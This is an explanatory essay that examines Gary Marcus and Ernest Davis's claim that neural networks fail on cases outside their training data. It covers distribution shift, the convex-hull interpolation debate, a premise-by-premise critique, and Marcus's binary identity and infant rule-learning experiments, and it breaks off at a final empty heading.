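# Gary Marcus's argument that an open-ended world never supplies enough training data

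## What it means for a case to lie outside the training data

Most artificial intelligence today uses machine learning, in which a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, often writing with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, argues that these programs work on cases near their training examples but fail on unusual ones, and that an open-ended world keeps producing unusual cases however much data anyone collects. The experiments behind the argument go back to 1997. People still disagree about it, partly because "near", "unusual" and "outside the training data" have each had several meanings.

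### Networks, weights and test sets

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) uses the example of a network that decides whether a small grey image shows a cat. The image is 28 pixels by 28, so the input is a list of 784 brightness values. The first layer of the network multiplies these values by weights and adds up the results to make a new list of numbers. In the most common design, it then replaces every negative number with zero. The next layer does the same to the new list, and this repeats until the last layer gives a probability for "cat" and one for "not a cat". A network with many such layers is called deep.

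The network's weights start out random, so its answers are random too. The training program compares the network's output on an example with the correct label, uses back-propagation to work out how a small change in each weight would change the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds, the outputs on the training examples are mostly right.

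This procedure doesn't check what the function does elsewhere. Freeborn explains that a network that multiplies, adds and zeroes out is a patchwork of flat pieces joined at their edges. Training bends the patchwork until it fits the data. If the training points follow a wave between 0 and 10, the network can match the wave there. Far enough past 10, the patchwork has no more joins, so the output continues in a straight line.

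A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next word, or piece of a word. Its training text needs no separate labels, because the next word in a document serves as the label for the words before it. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022), a broad survey, describes how a network trained this way on a very large body of text becomes the common base for many different tasks. Companies publish little about their training text, so an outsider often cannot tell whether it included a particular question or one very like it. This makes it much harder to show that a case is new to a language model than to a cat detector.

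Developers measure success on a test set, a group of examples kept back from training. Normally they shuffle one collection and split it, so the training and test examples come from the same source. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the error rate on the test set is then an unbiased estimate of the error rate on all cases from that source, and that the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases. With 10,000 test cases, the estimate is accurate to about one percentage point. This guarantee applies only to cases from the same source. The textbook describes a company that trained a roadside detector for driverless cars with the help of images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the network had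 learned to detect that texture.

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the standard terms, in-distribution and out-of-distribution generalization. A translation program trained on United Nations documents shows in-distribution generalization if it translates other United Nations documents well. If it also handles requests from ordinary users, who write more colloquially and in sentences of different lengths, it shows out-of-distribution generalization. A high score on an ordinary test set is evidence only of in-distribution generalization, however large the test set is.

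### When the data change

The training distribution is the probability distribution that generates a system's training examples. It describes the whole source (these cameras, these streets, these months), and the training set is a sample from it. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives any probability. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source that differs from the training distribution, and distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. An OOD input can still lie inside the support of the training distribution. For example, two towns have different distributions over much the same scenes if it snows on half of all days in one and on one day in a hundred in the other.

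New data can differ from the training data in several ways. Sometimes only the inputs change, and the right answer for any given input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images that has to work at night. In concept shift, the relation between input and output changes. For example, names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so the correct translation of the same word can depend on where the speaker lives. Sometimes a new category appears, such as a traffic sign introduced after training ended.

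Researchers use different terms for the arrival of new categories. Hodge and colleagues include it under "label shift", a term that in *Dive into Deep Learning* covers only a change in how common the existing categories are, as when a disease spreads. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it "semantic shift". The practical differences are clearer. Night-time images would have helped the daytime vision system, but a classifier that doesn't have the new sign among its possible outputs will get the sign wrong whatever its weights are.

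No learner can cope with every shift. The textbook gives an extreme case in which the images stay the same, but from tomorrow every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. Nobody could detect this from the images alone. Arjovsky concludes more generally that out-of-distribution generalization is unsolvable without assumptions about how the new data relate to the old. This limit applies to people too, so a criticism of neural networks has to be that they fail on changes people handle easily, rather than on changes in general.

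### Three ways for a case to be new

Picture a driverless car coming up to a pedestrian crossing. Its network learned from two years of recordings on the streets of one city.

Suppose a police officer on horseback is waiting at the kerb. The city has mounted police, so the recordings could contain such a scene, and perhaps four clips do. This is a rare case inside the support, the range of scenes the source can produce. Whether a particular training set includes it is partly luck, because the training set is only a sample from that source. More recording on the same streets will eventually capture more horses, though a great many other things may be just as rare.

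Suppose the horse is crossing against the light, at night, in snow. The recordings have plenty of night, plenty of snow, plenty of pedestrians crossing against the light and a few horses, but never this combination. The city could well produce it, so it may count as inside the support, but waiting to record it is a poor plan because the number of combinations grows quickly with each added factor. Fifty kinds of road user doing ten kinds of thing in ten kinds of weather and four levels of light already make 20,000 scenes, with only one road user in each. The network's success therefore depends on whether it can handle the parts separately and put them together. Rohlfs gives the example of a picture of a lion on a city block, which any person recognizes at once but some popular image classifiers got wrong.

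Finally, suppose that the thing at the crossing is a delivery robot, a type that went on sale after the last recording. This case lies outside the support, since even ten times as many cameras would not have recorded one in those two years. Hodge and colleagues draw a similar line with traffic signs: a rare European sign may have too few training images for the network to learn it, whereas a Chinese sign is something that the makers of a car for the European market never planned for. They also describe the "closed-world assumption", the common practice of assuming that all future data will come from the training distribution. That assumption fails in an open world, where nobody can list the possible situations in advance.

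The boundaries between these sorts of novelty are blurry. Nobody knows the exact support of real data, and if camera noise can produce any pattern of pixels, then every image has some tiny probability. In practice, "outside the support" means too improbable for any realistic amount of data to include. The delivery robot can also be seen as a new combination of wheels, a box and a little flag. The distinction is still useful because evidence about one sort of novelty does not carry over to the others. A network that gets better at handling horses after training on ten times as much recorded data may be no better at handling robots. People use "edge case" for any unusual situation with few or no close matches in the training data, so the term can refer to any of the three scenes.

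### Interpolation and the convex hull

Interpolation means estimating a value between known points, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. If a child is 116 centimetres tall at six and 128 at eight, a straight line through those points gives a sensible estimate of 122 at seven, but it also gives a height of 2.6 metres at thirty. Marcus (2018) argues in *Deep Learning* that neural networks interpolate within the training space, his name for a cloud of points around their training examples, but do not extrapolate beyond it.

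"Between" has an obvious meaning when each data point is a single number, such as age, but it needs a definition when each point consists of 784 numbers. As late as 2020, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* reported finding no definition in the machine-learning literature and used the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. For points on a flat sheet, *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) draws the hull as a polygon, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around pins. A prediction for a new point counts as interpolation if the point lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

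Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that networks hardly ever interpolate under this definition. A new point falls outside the hull if it is extreme in even one direction, and a space of many dimensions has many directions. With 100 training examples and one feature, a new example from the same source falls outside the range of the old ones about 2 per cent of the time. With 100 independent features, it stays within range on all of them only about 13 per cent of the time (0.98 to the power 100). The chance that it falls inside the hull is lower still, because the hull is smaller than the box those ranges mark out.

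Balestriero and colleagues cite an exact result for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. With fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, the chance that a new point lies inside their hull goes to zero as d grows. That threshold is roughly 26,000 points for 40 dimensions, 18 million for 60 and 11 trillion for 100. For a small grey image with 784 brightness values, it has 116 digits. Real images do not fill a ball evenly, so these figures are only a guide, but in experiments on three standard image collections, new images also became less likely to lie inside the hull as the number of dimensions grew. In one experiment, the researchers passed photographs through a trained network and kept some of the 512 numbers it used to represent each one. With 10 of these numbers, picked at random, 90 per cent of the test photographs from the large ImageNet collection lay inside the hull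 of the training photographs. With 20 it was 26 per cent, and with 30 it was 1 per cent.

Balestriero and colleagues concluded that the models in use are all extrapolating, and that since those models perform very well, extrapolation cannot be a sign of poor performance. This refutes the idea that networks succeed because new cases fall inside the convex hull of the training data, but it weakens Marcus's argument much less, for two reasons. First, the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so the experiments involved no distribution shift. A photograph can lie outside the hull and still be ordinary. Second, Marcus never used the hull to define what lies outside the training data. In his own experiment with binary numbers, every number missing from the training set lies outside the hull, because a corner of a cube is never inside the hull of other corners.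 Yet the network got some of those numbers right and others wrong, and he wanted to explain that difference. Balestriero and colleagues themselves end by asking for geometric definitions that fit actual performance better.

A point halfway along a curve between two training points lies off the straight line that joins them, so it is outside their convex hull even though it is between them on the curve. Many researchers think that natural images lie on something like a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Balestriero and colleagues had already pointed out that this does not bring new images inside the hull if the hull is measured in the full space. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, measured position on the surface instead. He applied an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to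 a few numbers and then reconstructs it, to the last hidden layer of several small image classifiers. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images lay inside the hull of the training images. Distance to the nearest training examples, which is close to what Marcus meant by a cloud of points, predicted accuracy better than the hull did.

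The reply is also limited, because the classifiers and the two image collections were small and, again, no data came from a different source. The small space is a product of the trained network, and two images are close in it partly because the network already treats them alike. An engineer therefore cannot use that closeness to predict, before training, which cases will fail. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, in that most predictions extrapolate in the hull sense but come close to interpolating along the surface, and networks probably do badly off the surface. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, uses a separate word, hyperpolation, for estimates outside the subspace or surface that holds all the data. For example, if every recording came from a dry day, wetness never varied, so a wet road is neither between the examples nor further along any line through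 them.

The geometry does not settle whether Marcus is right, but it shows that his claim depends on how "near the training data" is defined. If it just means "wherever the network succeeds", the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. A fair test requires deciding which cases count as far away before seeing how the network performs on them.

Marcus was in New York University's departments of psychology and neural science when he published that 2018 critique. He had earlier studied how children learn language, and he worked with a research team at Geometric Intelligence, a startup that Uber later bought. Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, works on common-sense reasoning. The two reviewed that field together in 2015, using questions such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

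## The argument of Marcus and Davis, premise by premise

Marcus and Davis made their argument in pieces, in interviews, papers, newsletter posts and a book, over about ten years. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Learned systems are reliable only near their training examples.
2. An open world keeps producing cases that are far from any finite set of examples.
3. More data widens the region that the examples cover, but never covers the world.
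4. So data alone does not make a system reliable in an open world.
5. So a reliable system needs abstract knowledge, the ability to reason, and world models, which are internal representations of a situation that the system can update and use to predict what follows.

### Reliable near the examples

The oldest evidence for step 1 is Marcus's 1990s experiment, in which small networks learned to copy even binary numbers but failed on odd ones. He thinks today's much larger networks have the same weakness. In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, an interview about their 2019 book, he and Davis said that deep learning is often very effective if a task has an immense amount of training data and future cases are fundamentally similar to those data. They said it works poorly when data are scarce or circumstances change, and that even changes that look trivial to a person can cause mistakes. For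 example, a program that learned to read black text on white may do badly with white text on black.

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, called the result "pointillistic" intelligence, meaning that a system works in many cases but fails, somewhat unpredictably, in others that look much the same. One of his examples is an image classifier that recognized school buses in general but not one tipped over on a snowy road. Another is GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Marcus gave it a short text in which someone drops clothes off at the dry cleaners, hasn't picked them up yet, and asks where they are. GPT-2 continued with "at my mom's house", which is a location, as the question requires, but the wrong one.

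These examples show that the systems were unreliable, but they don't fit step 1 well. A trip to the dry cleaners is not an unusual situation, and to a person, a tipped-over school bus still looks a lot like other school buses. If a network fails on cases that look close to its training examples, then either it is unreliable even near those examples, or the cases are not close for the network. The remark about white text suggests that Marcus and Davis would choose the second explanation. That explanation makes the practical problem worse, because a user can't tell by looking at a new case whether the system will handle it. It also makes a fair test harder, because such a test requires deciding in advance which cases are far from the training examples.

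How much this matters depends on the task. In an interview, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, Marcus (2016) pointed out that nobody minds if a program recommends three books they like and a fourth they don't, but that a driverless car has to be right almost 100 per cent of the time. The argument is about tasks like driving, where a rare mistake can have very serious consequences.

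### Closed and open domains

Step 2 rests on a contrast between closed and open domains. In *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis argue that AI's achievements until then had come in closed systems with fixed rules, whereas the real world is complex and open-ended.

Marcus's most detailed example of a closed domain is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play old Atari video games by trial and error. At any moment the joystick can point in one of eight directions or stay in the middle, and the player either presses the fire button or doesn't, which makes eighteen choices. The program could also easily play the same game over and over. A household robot could do a vast number of things next, and it has to learn from far fewer attempts because some mistakes, such as Marcus's example of putting a cat in the dishwasher, are unacceptable even once.

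In 2018 Marcus added two more closed domains, ImageNet and the board game Go. In ImageNet, a network learned from roughly a million photographs and only had to sort them into about a thousand categories. In Go, the rules never vary. He contrasted these with politics and economics, which change constantly, and with language, where people keep producing new sentences. He also asked how best to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and wrote that we could not learn the answer from any training set. That example is less convincing now, because the training text of a modern language model contains a great deal of advice about bicycles.

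A domain can be closed even if it has an enormous number of possible cases. Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a Go program constantly encounters positions it never saw in training. But the rules of Go are complete and known in advance, so developers can have the program play against itself and produce as many examples as they like, from much the same source as the games it will play later. Nobody has a complete set of rules that generates everything that can happen on a street or in a conversation. Step 2 makes most sense as a claim that we lack such rules for open-ended domains, rather than a claim about the number of possible cases.

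Marcus used the contrast to answer Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a score). In an essay called *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that 70 years of AI research had shown that general methods that exploit computing power are far more effective than methods built on human knowledge. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples were games, speech recognition and object classification, which are all closed domains, so they don't show what will happen in open ones. This is a fair objection to Sutton's inference, but it doesn't show that computing power will fail in open domains.

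The reply also depends on a clearer line between closed and open tasks than there is. In the 2016 interview, Marcus said that speech recognition worked well for white men speaking their native language in a quiet room, but much less well for women, children, non-native speakers or anyone in a noisy place. The same task looked closed or open depending on who was talking and where.

Marcus's two best-known examples of open-ended problems are a parade and the Apollo 13 mission. Even a driver who has seen few parades can notice the crowd and decide to stop and wait. A driverless car might do the same, or it might get confused because the crowd doesn't match what it has learned about individual pedestrians. On Apollo 13, the astronauts were running out of breathable air in a damaged spacecraft, and people had to improvise a fix for an air filter problem. Marcus doubted that a program that learns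 by trial and error, with no built-in knowledge, could find such a one-off solution.

These examples support different claims. A parade, like the police horse at the crossing, is rare but will eventually turn up in the recordings, so it shows only that data collection is slow to catch up. The Apollo 13 problem could not have been in any earlier recording, so it is much better evidence that collection can never catch up completely. But the engineers knew every part they had to work with, and only the combination was new. Whether networks can handle new combinations of familiar things is a separate experimental question.

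### What more data can do

Marcus grants that extra data can help. He wrote in 2018 that with infinite data and infinite computing resources "there might be little need for any other technique", but he objects that real data are always finite. In the same paper he accepted that data augmentation, which makes extra training examples by altering existing ones, can broaden the training space, though he thought it helped more with images than with language.

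In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* (2023), Marcus reprinted long passages from the 2016 interview and wrote that nearly every word still applied. But he acknowledged that snow and rain, his 2016 examples of conditions that were difficult for driverless cars, were no longer as much of a problem. Although the covered region had grown in this case, he kept the general claim that "there's always something new" however much data a company collects. His new example was a car that had got stuck in concrete.

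Step 3 predicts this, since the cars improved on the cases they had data for and other cases remained. But the argument could become impossible to refute if, each time companies solve one problem, such as snow, a critic moves on to another, such as concrete. Testing it requires measuring how quickly the remaining failures become rarer. A car that failed at one crossing in ten billion would still not handle every case, but it would be very safe. Step 3 therefore supports step 4 only if the remaining cases are frequent or serious enough to matter.

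In *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, a discussion of Marcus's critique, Tsimenidis (2020) argued, without taking measurements, that no amount of training data can be adequate in an open-ended system. His reasons were that more data only broadens the range of interpolation, and that a finite set of examples cannot approximate an infinite space of problems.

A finite set of examples can cover an infinite set of cases if every new case is close to an old one, or if the system has learned a rule that holds everywhere. For example, there are infinitely many temperatures between 0 and 40 degrees, but a few dozen readings are enough to calibrate a thermometer for all of them. Tsimenidis himself makes an exception for functions that are very simple or periodic. Step 3 therefore depends on step 2 to establish that new cases keep turning up far from the old ones, and on step 1 to establish that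 the system has not learned a rule that covers them.

Marcus's own reason for step 3 is better. He argued in 2020 that systems relying on memory and similarity in effect try to approximate the probability of everything that could happen in the world. He thought this was unlikely to work because the number of possible situations multiplies with every factor that can vary, as it did with the road users, weather and light at the pedestrian crossing.

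He added that "More data alone is probably not going to solve this" and gave the example of Meena, a Google chatbot trained on 341 gigabytes of text, almost ten times as much as GPT-2. In one conversation it named Avenged Sevenfold as its favourite band and then, one question later, as its least favourite. This is weak evidence about the coverage of training data, because a question about favourite bands is very ordinary. Marcus's explanation was that Meena kept no lasting record of its preferences. If so, the example belongs with step 5, as a case of a system that lacked a world model it needed.

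### From "data is not enough" to "reasoning is needed"

Marcus moves from step 4 to step 5 in a single sentence of the 2020 paper. He argues that because nobody can encode every scenario in advance or count on always being able to interpolate between known cases, robustness requires a system that reasons from background knowledge. He illustrates this with a syllogism in which people learn that all humans are mortal and apply it to whoever comes up, rather than memorizing that Plato was mortal, that Aristotle was mortal, and so on for billions of people. Similarly, someone who knows some general facts about containers and liquids can work out how to use an oddly shaped tea kettle with a nearly hidden spout.

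But step 5 could be false even if step 4 is true. Data alone might not make a system reliable because nothing can make a system fully reliable in an open world. Or the remedy might be something less ambitious than reasoning, such as keeping a car to streets it has mapped, adding backup systems, or having the car call a person when it is unsure. Marcus also recommends redundancy and mechanisms for detecting failures, but as additions to reasoning.

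Another objection is that a network might learn to reason from data. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who debated Marcus in December 2019, bet that variants of deep learning could achieve the symbol-like computation that people perform, using very different methods from classical AI. If he is right, reliable systems need to reason, but nobody has to build the reasoning in. Step 5 would then be true without supporting Marcus's proposal to combine neural networks with explicit symbols.

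So step 5 needs its own evidence, and Marcus offers the examples of people and ordinary computer programs. Both appear in his 2024 newsletter post *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, which discussed a crash involving an overturned double trailer. Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had explained that the car's system had not been trained on pictures of overturned double trailers and could not identify what was in front of it. He said a person would have seen that something big was in the middle of the road. Marcus concluded that a driver needs a general rule, "don't run into big things", that works for familiar and unfamiliar things alike. He also pointed to calculators, which multiply large numbers correctly whether or not anyone has multiplied them before, because the procedure applies to all numbers.

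Both comparisons leave out the step of recognizing what is there. A rule about big things only helps if the system can tell that a big thing is ahead, and in Koopman's account the car failed to do this. A calculator doesn't have this problem because someone types the numbers in. Marcus recognized this difficulty with CYC, a project that began in 1984 and has spent thousands of person-years writing common-sense knowledge in formal logic. He wrote that too little in the world comes ready-packaged in a form that CYC can use. He also suspected that CYC was brittle, because its answers depend on exactly which facts are in its database. A system built on explicit knowledge can therefore have a coverage problem too.

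Marcus's conclusion allows for this, because he argues that systems combining learning with symbols are necessary for robust intelligence but not sufficient. In a 2025 interview with Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, he said that such a combination "might get us part of the way there".

### "They cannot" and "you cannot rely on them"

Step 1 has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, learned systems cannot handle cases far from their training examples. On the weak reading they sometimes can, but nobody can rely on them to do so. Five of Marcus's texts, in order, show which of these he has claimed:

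- In 2016 he said that snow, rain and unfamiliar things were "difficult" for driverless cars, and that a car from Palo Alto might not generalize well to New York.
- In 2018 he wrote that the small networks of his early experiments "simply couldn't generalize outside their training space". The same paper says of modern deep learning that its answers "often cannot be fully trusted".
- The 2024 post has both readings. Unusual circumstances "often" lead to absurd answers, but far enough from the training examples generative AI "will fail".
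- In June 2025, Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, wrote that the generalizations of neural networks "tend to break down" outside the training distribution. He also wrote that the newest language models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, fail to reason beyond it "reliably".
- In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, granted that language models do well on benchmarks and have, in some cases, correctly solved open problems in mathematics. They argued that flexibility, generality and reliability remain elusive.

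Marcus was already making the weak claim in 2016 and still making the strong one in 2024, so his wording hasn't moved steadily from strong to weak. In the papers, the unqualified "couldn't" applies to the small networks he had tested himself, while "will fail", which is about current systems, comes from a newsletter post. The latest statement makes only the weak claim. Readers who know Marcus from his slogans will probably think he holds the strong view, and some of his supporters do hold it. Tsimenidis wrote that when neural networks have to extrapolate, "their failure is absolute".

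A system would provide evidence against the strong reading if it succeeded, often enough to rule out luck, on cases that someone had classified before the test as far from its training data. The open mathematics problems that models have solved are a reasonable candidate, because they had no known solution that a model could have copied from its training text. Someone who holds the strong reading could answer that the solutions only recombined known techniques, and so were near the training data after all.

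That answer makes the strong reading true by definition. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard took a similar position in an interview that readers of the forum LessWrong discussed under the title *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*. He said that language models can't extrapolate outside their training distribution, but that the distribution is so big, and there are so many ways to interpolate within it, that nobody really knows where the limits are. One participant in the discussion asked what would then count as outside. If "inside" includes everything anyone has written and everything a model can form by recombining it, however abstractly, then people can call a case "outside" only after the model has failed on it.

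The weak reading is harder to refute. Solving one open problem, or a hundred, doesn't show how often a system fails on unfamiliar problems. Refuting the weak reading would take error rates showing that a system does about as well on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones, across many kinds of task. The absurd answers that Marcus collects in his newsletter do little to support it either, because they show that mistakes happen but not how common they are.

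Controlled comparisons are much more useful. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) varied simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty. Reasoning models did clearly better than ordinary language models, but their results still fluctuated strongly from one variation to the next. This supports the weak reading and also shows progress, which is incompatible with the strong reading.

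### People as the standard of comparison

The weak reading also needs a standard of reliability. Every system makes some mistakes in an open world, so without a standard a critic could always call it unreliable. In 2020 Marcus wrote that a robust AI should apply what it knows flexibly and reliably, as we would expect an ordinary adult to. This standard is sensible because no learner can cope with every possible change in the data.

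However, people fail on unusual cases too, as a reader of Marcus's newsletter pointed out in the comments. People also try to recognize patterns and often get them wrong, as when speculators mispredict prices, yet on most days they manage to work, eat and drive. The reply in the discussion was that people do more than recognize patterns, since they can understand and apply a deductive method after a short explanation and a few examples. Marcus makes the same reply with the parade and the overturned trailer, where people can fall back on reasoning when their experience runs out.

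The reply explains how people could cope with unusual cases, but it doesn't show how often they do. The parade is imagined, and Koopman gave his opinion of what a person would have seen, not a test result. Marcus himself lists confirmation bias, motivated reasoning and other common human errors, and hopes that AI will avoid them.

The reasoning in the parade example is also very simple. "There are a lot of people, so wait" is a cautious default that a programmer could write in one line, provided the car can tell that something is odd. Real driving needs more, because stopping can be the wrong choice. Marcus's 2023 post mentions ten driverless cars that lost contact with their control centre and stalled in the middle of a busy street. So the reply is plausible, but to establish it someone would have to give people and machines the same unfamiliar cases and count the mistakes.

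In 2025 Marcus faced a sharper form of the objection. Researchers at Apple had found that language models broke down on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With eight discs, the shortest solution takes 255 moves. Marcus agreed that many people get the eight-disc version wrong. He answered that people invented computers to do long, tedious tasks reliably, and that advanced AI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of machines. He added that people often fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a system with gigabytes of it.

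This changes the standard from an ordinary adult, in 2020, to a combination of a person and a calculator. It's reasonable to want an AI that can solve the Tower of Hanoi, and a conventional program does so easily. But if many people also fail at eight discs, the result shows only that language models are worse than a purpose-built program at carrying out a long procedure, not that they generalize worse than people do. Marcus needs the human standard for step 5, because his case for reasoning depends on people coping with situations that machines can't.

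Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a more direct comparison in their 2026 statement, which describes an experiment where people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final classifications often matched. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the input contained signs of uncertainty. This is only indirect evidence about novelty, because rating a news source is not an edge case in the way an overturned trailer is. It does suggest, though, that people have an advantage that doesn't require reasoning the problem through. For example, a driver who notices that a scene is strange can slow down before working out what it is.

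## The identity experiment: why a network can fail outside its training space

Step 1 of the argument began as a claim about how children learn to speak. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a small neural network that learned from examples to form the past tense of English verbs. They offered it as evidence that a child could do the same without learning a rule. Sandeep Prasada and Steven Pinker later found that the network turned the made-up verbs "slace" into "fraced" and "ploanth" into "bro", whereas people add "-ed" even to words that sound nothing like the verbs they know. Pinker, Marcus and several colleagues proposed that people use two systems. An associative memory, much like a neural network, holds irregular verbs such as "sing" and "sang", and a rule adds "-ed" to any other stem. The rule covers a verb nobody has used before, such as "out-Gorbachev",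 because it refers to a variable, a placeholder that can stand for any stem.

Marcus then argued in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) that the popular networks of the time could not learn such rules from any number of examples.

### Even and odd numbers

Marcus tested whether a network could learn the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns its input unchanged. Like adding "-ed", it gives a different output for every input, so a learner can't get new cases right by sorting them into categories it already has. He used a multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which each unit sends its activity to every unit in the next layer. It had ten input, ten hidden and ten output units, and each input or output unit stood for one digit of a binary number. The network learned to copy all 1,024 possible inputs when he trained it on all of them, but when he trained it only on even numbers,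 which end in 0 in binary, it did not copy odd ones. Given ten 1s, it returned nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples or the number of hidden units and layers made no difference.

The network can copy unseen even numbers. In a four-digit version that Marcus described in 2020, a network trained on 0010, 0100, 1000 and 1010 typically copied 0110, 1100 and 1110 correctly but turned 0011 into 0010 and 1111 into 1110.

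Marcus explained the difference with the idea of a training space. Each input can be described as a list of features, each with two possible values. The last digit, for example, is either 0 or 1. An input lies inside the training space if each of its feature values appeared somewhere in the training examples, even if the combination is new, and outside it if any value never appeared. So 1110 is inside, because the examples included a 1 in each of the first three places, and 1111 is outside, because no example ended in 1.

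This definition lets a researcher sort the test cases before the network sees them, as a fair test requires. But it has little to do with distance. The inputs 1111 and 1110 differ in only one digit, the smallest possible difference, yet the network gets one wrong and the other right. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than step 1, namely that this kind of network doesn't learn what to do with a feature that never varied in training.

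Nothing in the examples makes 1111 the correct answer. Every training output ended in 0, so a final 0 is a reasonable guess, as Marcus pointed out, but he objected that people guess differently. For the binary numbers he relied on informal testing of adults, but he also cited an experiment in which DeLosh and colleagues taught people linear, quadratic and exponential functions. People could extend the functions beyond the range they had practised on, and a neural network could not do this adequately. People don't always generalize this freely. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, describes a study in which researchers secretly altered the feedback people received while pointing at one or two targets with a computer mouse. People corrected their aim near those targets but made much smaller corrections further away.

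### Why the last digit never gets trained

Back-propagation changes each weight leading into an output unit by this amount:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activity of the sending unit

The learning rate is a fixed number that sets the step size. The error signal of an output unit is (target − output) × output × (1 − output), so it is positive if the output was too low and negative if it was too high.

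When a network learns to copy the eight even binary numbers from 0000 to 1110, its last input is always 0. Each weight update is proportional to the activity of the sending unit, so the weights from the last input keep their random starting values. The target for the last output is also always 0, so its error signal is always negative, and every update lowers the weights to it from whichever inputs are on.

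To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the network has no hidden layer and none of the constant terms that real networks add. All four weights into the last output start at 0.2, the learning rate is 1, and the first example is 1010. The two inputs that are 1 contribute 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which the output unit's S-shaped function turns into about 0.60. The target is 0, so the error signal is −0.60 × 0.60 × 0.40, or about −0.14. The weights from the first and third digits drop from 0.2 to about 0.06, while those from the second and fourth stay at 0.2 because those digits were 0. A later example such as 0100 will lower the second weight, but no training example will ever change the fourth.

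If the first three weights have reached −3 after many rounds, the total for the test input 1111 is −3 − 3 − 3 + 0.2 = −8.8. This gives an output of about 0.0002, so the last digit is 0. The first three outputs are 1 because 1111 differs from the training example 1110 only by the small random contribution of the last digit, and the network therefore outputs 1110.

A hidden layer doesn't help. The weights from the last input to the hidden units also stay fixed, since their update contains the same factor of 0. Each output unit also has its own weights from the hidden units, which change only according to that unit's error. The fourth output therefore learns only to stay off, whatever the first three learn about copying. Marcus called these two properties input independence and output independence, and together training independence. He acknowledged that output units influence one another indirectly,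 because they all help shape the hidden layer, but each still has to learn separately what to do with the hidden layer's signals.

The equations prove that training never pushes the last output towards copying. They don't prove that the network must get every odd number wrong, because one of the untouched weights could happen to start at a value that gives the right answer.

The result also depends on giving each digit its own unit. A network with a single input unit, whose activity is the number itself, can copy any number once its one weight reaches 1. Marcus accepted this but argued that such a network is itself a copy instruction. It can only learn linear functions, so it could never learn, for example, which telephone number belongs to which person.

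### Seven-month-old infants

Adults may generalize freely only because school taught them algebra, in which case their success would be weak evidence about how the mind works in general. Marcus and three colleagues therefore tested seven-month-old infants in 1999. Each infant listened for two minutes to three-word "sentences" that followed one pattern, either ABA, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", or ABB. The researchers then played sentences made entirely of new words, half with the familiar pattern and half with the other, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". They measured how long the infants looked at a flashing light by the loudspeaker.

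The infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar, so they could tell the patterns apart even in words they had not heard during the two minutes. In a further experiment, infants distinguished AAB from ABB. Both patterns contain an immediate repetition, so noticing a repeated word would not have been enough to tell them apart. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants learn algebra-like rules, such as "the first item is the same as the third". A network that the researchers trained on the same sentences did not generalize to the new words, because each new word had its own input unit and training had never changed the weights from that unit.

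*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) recounts the dispute that followed. McClelland and Plaut criticized the conclusion about rules but agreed with Marcus that a network generalizes only if new cases activate some of the same units as old ones, at least somewhere inside it. Other researchers recoded the syllables, or trained the networks beforehand, so that old and new syllables shared features.

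Suppose, for example, that an infant's hearing already registers whether each syllable repeats the one before it. Then "ga ti ti" and "wo fe fe" both register as "different, same", while "ga ti ga" registers as "different, different". A learner that only counts how often things occur could tell the two patterns apart. The looking times fit this explanation as well as they fit rules, but it leaves open how the infant's hearing detects that two sounds are the same when both are new.

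### What people bring to the test

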